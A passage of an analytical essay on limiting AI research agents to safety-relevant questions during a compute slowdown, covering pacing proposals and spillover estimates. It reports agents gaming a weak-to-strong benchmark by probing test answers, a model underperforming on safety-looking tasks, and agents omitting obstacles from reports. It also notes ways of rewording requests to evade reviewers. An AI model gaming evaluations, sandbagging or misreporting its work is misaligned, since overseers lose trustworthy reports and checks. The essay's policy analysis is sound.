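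Staff could review the agents' finished work before release and withhold any results that would advance capabilities too much. They would then be judging results they had already seen. Anthropic made a similar decision when it redacted METR's assessment, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat. Withholding a result from publication also doesn't keep it from the laboratory's own capability team.

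### Sorting six requests

The table applies the rule to six requests that a laboratory might plausibly give its agents.

| Request | Decision | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this model become sycophantic? | Allow | The answer may explain how models learn to weigh evidence |
| Why does this agent leave obstacles out of its reports? | Allow | Little |
| Why do agents give up on long tasks? | Unclear | Persistence during training affects which skills a model acquires |
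| How can a weak model supervise a stronger one? | Unclear | The answer may draw more ability from the stronger model |
| When in training does a model learn to recognise safety tests? | Reject | This is a skill, but safety researchers need to understand it |
| Which data order teaches tool use fastest? | Reject | Someone could reword it as a question about a tendency |

The easiest way around the rule is to reword the question. Someone who wants to know which data order teaches tool use fastest could ask which order makes a model most inclined to use a tool when it needs one. The experiments could be almost identical, since both would train models on the same examples in different orders and count successful tool uses. A reviewer could ask the assistants to count only tasks that the model already completes when told to use the tool. The experiment would then measure inclination much more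 than skill, but the reviewer would have to read the experimental design as well as the question.

The rule also fails when the answer to a question about dispositions can be used to improve capabilities. An agent studying sycophancy might discover how training determines the weight a model gives each source, which would help developers build better research agents. A reviewer could not have predicted this from the request.

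Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face the same problem in defining which uses of compute a slowdown should restrict. They don't think a perfect boundary is feasible, and they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. They suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if it proves too hard to judge. An equally strict reviewer would reject four of the six requests in the table, and safety researchers have good reasons to make three of those four.

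Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This makes sense for a limit on large training runs, but it would miss a small experiment that led to a valuable training method.

### The weak-to-strong study

AI agents have already worked on the request about weak supervision, which is probably the hardest of the six to classify. People may one day have to train models that are more capable than they are, and researchers imitate this by having a weak model teach a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. A teacher with half a billion weights judged which of two chatbot replies was better, often wrongly, and a student with 4 billion weights had to learn from those judgements.

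The agents tried to maximise

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score),

where the best score is the one that the student reaches after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the best score is 80%. Recovering 23% of the gap, as two human researchers did by tuning four existing methods, would bring the student to about 65%. Recovering 97%, as the agents did, would bring it to about 79%. (The scores of 60% and 80% are invented.)

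One of the agents' methods shows why the study is hard to classify. Before any training, it asks the student for its own opinion, using several wordings of the question. It also estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example. It then combines the two using Bayes' rule:

P(reply is better) ∝ P(teacher's judgement, if that reply is better) × student's initial probability.

Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time, but the student initially gives reply B a 90% chance of being better. The method then gives B a probability of 79%, so the student trains mainly towards B even though the teacher prefers A, and much of what it learns is to act on information it already had.

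By the definitions above, this is elicitation, because the best score already counts as part of the student's capability. But a developer can ordinarily reach that score only by training on correct answers, and for a task such as planning research there may be very few. A method that worked with unreliable judgements could then give a developer performance they couldn't get otherwise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that better methods of this kind could be used to train Claude to scope research projects, a skill that both safety researchers and capability teams would welcome.

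Most limits would have allowed the study because it used small public models, cost little, and addressed a well-known problem in AI safety. A stricter reviewer could have rejected it for drawing more ability out of a model, but rejecting it would have meant losing a possible way for people to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

The study has probably added little to capabilities so far. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task. Another top method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. They tested only one simple way of asking for the model's opinion, so a better version might work. If the methods don't work on commercial models,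 they have little value for either capability research or safety.

The agents also found ways to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Some worked out the correct test answers by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether their score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. A laboratory that told its agents only whether a model had passed a capability test could have a similar problem, because the agents could learn a lot about the test from many passes and failures.

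### Publishing safety work instead of classifying it

Sorting requests would be even harder for a regulator than for a company, because companies know more about their own research and have reasons to describe it favourably. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) concludes that a regulator would find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, and that most research will probably mix the two. It therefore proposes that companies publish their safety work instead of having to prove that it is safety work.

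Under one version of the plan, a company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research. It could also donate the safety share to nonprofits. A company that secretly used the safety share to improve its models would fund the work alone, then have to give the results to its competitors. Auditors would mostly need to check that the company had published the work. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to tolerate all of it going to capabilities, and raise it later if the rule was working.

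To forecast the plan's effects, the group assumes that the safety research would help capability research as much as another 5% of the company's compute. That is a fifth of the safety share, so five hours of safety computing would be worth one hour of capability computing. If r is this rate of spillover, then

effective capability share = 5% + r × 25%.

With r at one-fifth, the effective share is 10%, half of which comes from safety research. If r were one-fiftieth, the total would be 5.5%, and if it were one-half, 17.5%. The group assumed the value of one-fifth for its model and didn't measure it, so the plan could slow capability research much less than the 5% limit suggests.

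Publication could also increase the spillover. Suppose three similar companies each follow the rule, and each company's safety work yields spillover worth 5% of its compute. If they publish everything and none of it overlaps, each company can use findings worth 15%, which raises its effective capability share from 10% to 20%. Overlap would reduce this, perhaps by a lot. But even though the rule discourages deliberate capability research, it would still spread companies' accidental capability findings, including to developers in countries without the rule.

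Another drawback is that companies might keep their best models and training methods out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and ask auditors to approve other exceptions. The auditors would still make sure that companies published any progress on capabilities, whereas a laboratory reviewing results to limit capability uplift would withhold it. The publication rule is meant to remove a company's private advantage, even if that helps everyone else.

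The group also describes an alternative that would let companies keep safety findings private. Auditors would check that the company was using the compute for safety research, and estimate how much it would gain by applying any capability insights to its leading models. The government would then adjust the required safety share based on these gains. This brings back the difficult judgements that publication was supposed to avoid. But auditors inside a company could find out whether its capability team already knew about a finding, which is one of the hardest parts of the estimate for an outsider.

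Some limits would require auditors to draw fewer distinctions between kinds of research. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to recognise AI research, but they wouldn't have to separate safety research from capabilities research unless the rule made an exception for safety.

Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to limit the models instead of the research. Laboratories would agree on limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and would pass each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A sycophancy study could then go ahead whatever it revealed about skills. However, laboratories could collect better training methods while they waited and use them all as soon as the limit rose.

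In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every use of their chips so that auditors can check what share of compute goes to capability research. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, the error could exceed the 5% that the AI Futures Project would leave for capability research.

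### The case for automating alignment research

Any of these limits could slow automated safety research, and some people think AI safety depends on doing much more of it. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes an OpenAI team that set out in 2023 to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team later collapsed, but one of its leaders, Jan Leike, now runs similar work at Anthropic.

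Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that if AI greatly speeds up capability research while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, the people will probably run out of time. Carlsmith therefore wants to build AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, since a safe superintelligence could do that research too. The research AI could then help people with the harder problem of making superintelligence safe.

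Carlsmith expects experiments to be easier to automate than conceptual work, because people have a fairly good record of checking experimental science. They have a worse record in philosophy and futurism, where they often can't test an argument. Carlsmith plans to automate the experiments first, then use them to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. Most studies of how dispositions form are experiments, so agents limited to this subject could still do much of the first stage.

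Carlsmith argues that safety researchers shouldn't restrict themselves very much to avoid capabilities externalities. His reasons are that they can concentrate on making good use of AI labour that will exist anyway, and that companies already spend so much on capability research that safety researchers add relatively little.

This argument is good when capability research is running at full speed, but much weaker during a slowdown. If a company uses 60% of its compute for capability research, spillover worth another 5% of its compute raises the effective amount of capability research by a twelfth. If the company is allowed to use only 5%, the same spillover doubles the effective amount.

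Carlsmith also supports slowing AI development when safety requires it, and in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith describes making time for alignment research, including automated research, as the key goal of a slowdown. The essay, which Carlsmith wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic, warns that governments can monitor data centres more easily than new algorithms. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in

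8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months.

If published safety findings made algorithms improve 10% faster, the developer would catch up about two and a half months sooner. That is a significant loss if the pause was supposed to last two years, though the extra safety research could still be worth it.

### What the limit would lose and save

Some safety research requires knowledge of how skills form. Researchers need to know whether a model has learned to recognise tests in order to judge whether its good behaviour in them is genuine. They need to study how models acquire hacking skills to predict when models will be able to break into computer systems. The best fix for reward hacking may be to correct faulty training tasks, which also makes models better at programming. A strict limit would keep AI assistants out of all this work, and a few human researchers might not be able to replace them.

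The limit would also not cover general research tools. When Zhang and colleagues used the training settings from a Qwen model on a Llama model, with randomly mixed data, Llama's MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%. Their agent avoided such damage by searching for better settings and devoting 85% of the training to ordinary examples. Anyone who fine-tunes models has to choose such settings. The agent's code is public, so a developer could replace the examples of sycophancy with chemistry problems, although large companies probably have better tools already.

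Automated safety research may also be wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. Agents trained to win human approval are also likely to make the kinds of mistakes that people don't notice.

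Having more papers may not help if they share the same mistake. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006%.

But suppose all ten papers rely on the persona selection model, and all ten conclusions fail if that theory is badly wrong. If there is a 10% chance that it is, the chance that every paper is wrong is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues use this theory as an example of a shared assumption, but the numbers here are invented.

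Limiting agents to questions about dispositions would direct them towards results that are especially hard to check. If they accidentally found a better way to teach a skill, a capability team could quickly confirm it by trying it, so the accidental findings could be more reliable than the safety findings. Agents may also do safety research less well than other work. GPT-6 Astra completed less of a coding task when the task looked like safety research, so a laboratory that relied on it might get less safety research than expected.

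The strongest argument for the limit is that it could stop the most obvious capability research with little harm to safety. A new training recipe for skills probably helps capability research far more than a description of a bad tendency does, so rejecting requests for such recipes would prevent a lot of capability uplift, even if reviewers often misjudged requests about sycophancy and persistence. Reviewers could let agents study unclear cases but check the results before release. The limit would work best in a laboratory that wanted to follow its spirit. A company trying to get around it could reword its requests, and a regulator might not notice.

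The amount of remaining spillover also affects when companies should commit to spending more on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute between customers, safety research and capability research. In the model, committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside, unless the research also advances capabilities. In one scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety early on reduces the chance to 51%. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that reliably reducing spillover would make an early commitment more attractive.

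### What laboratories do now

No leading laboratory appears to have announced a rule barring its AI agents from studying how skills form. Anthropic uses Claude for AI research in general. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes ways to track this work and the compute it uses, but doesn't restrict what the agents may study. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August.

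In one week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted 6% of its research and development compute to safety. Safety's share of the compute that AI agents directed was 12%. The company counts work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations as safety research. It classifies work by subject rather than by effect on capabilities, so its definition would probably include both the discovery of induction heads and the weak-to-strong study.

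The 6% isn't directly comparable to the 25% in the AI Futures Project's plan, which is a share of all compute, including what a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's safety work would make up less than 6% of all its compute, so the company would have to increase that share more than fourfold to reach 25%. Safety research often needs less compute than training large models, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean that the company neglects safety.

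Anthropic already has some of the tools needed to enforce a limit on research topics. Infobae reports that the company's monitoring systems examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000. These systems checked for misbehaviour, but a similar one could flag an agent that had moved from studying flattery to testing faster ways to teach models to program.

Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to check its measurements. The evaluators could randomly sample safety projects and measure how often capability teams used the results and how much compute those results saved. A few months of these records would support a much better estimate of spillover than the assumption that it equals a fifth of the safety share.
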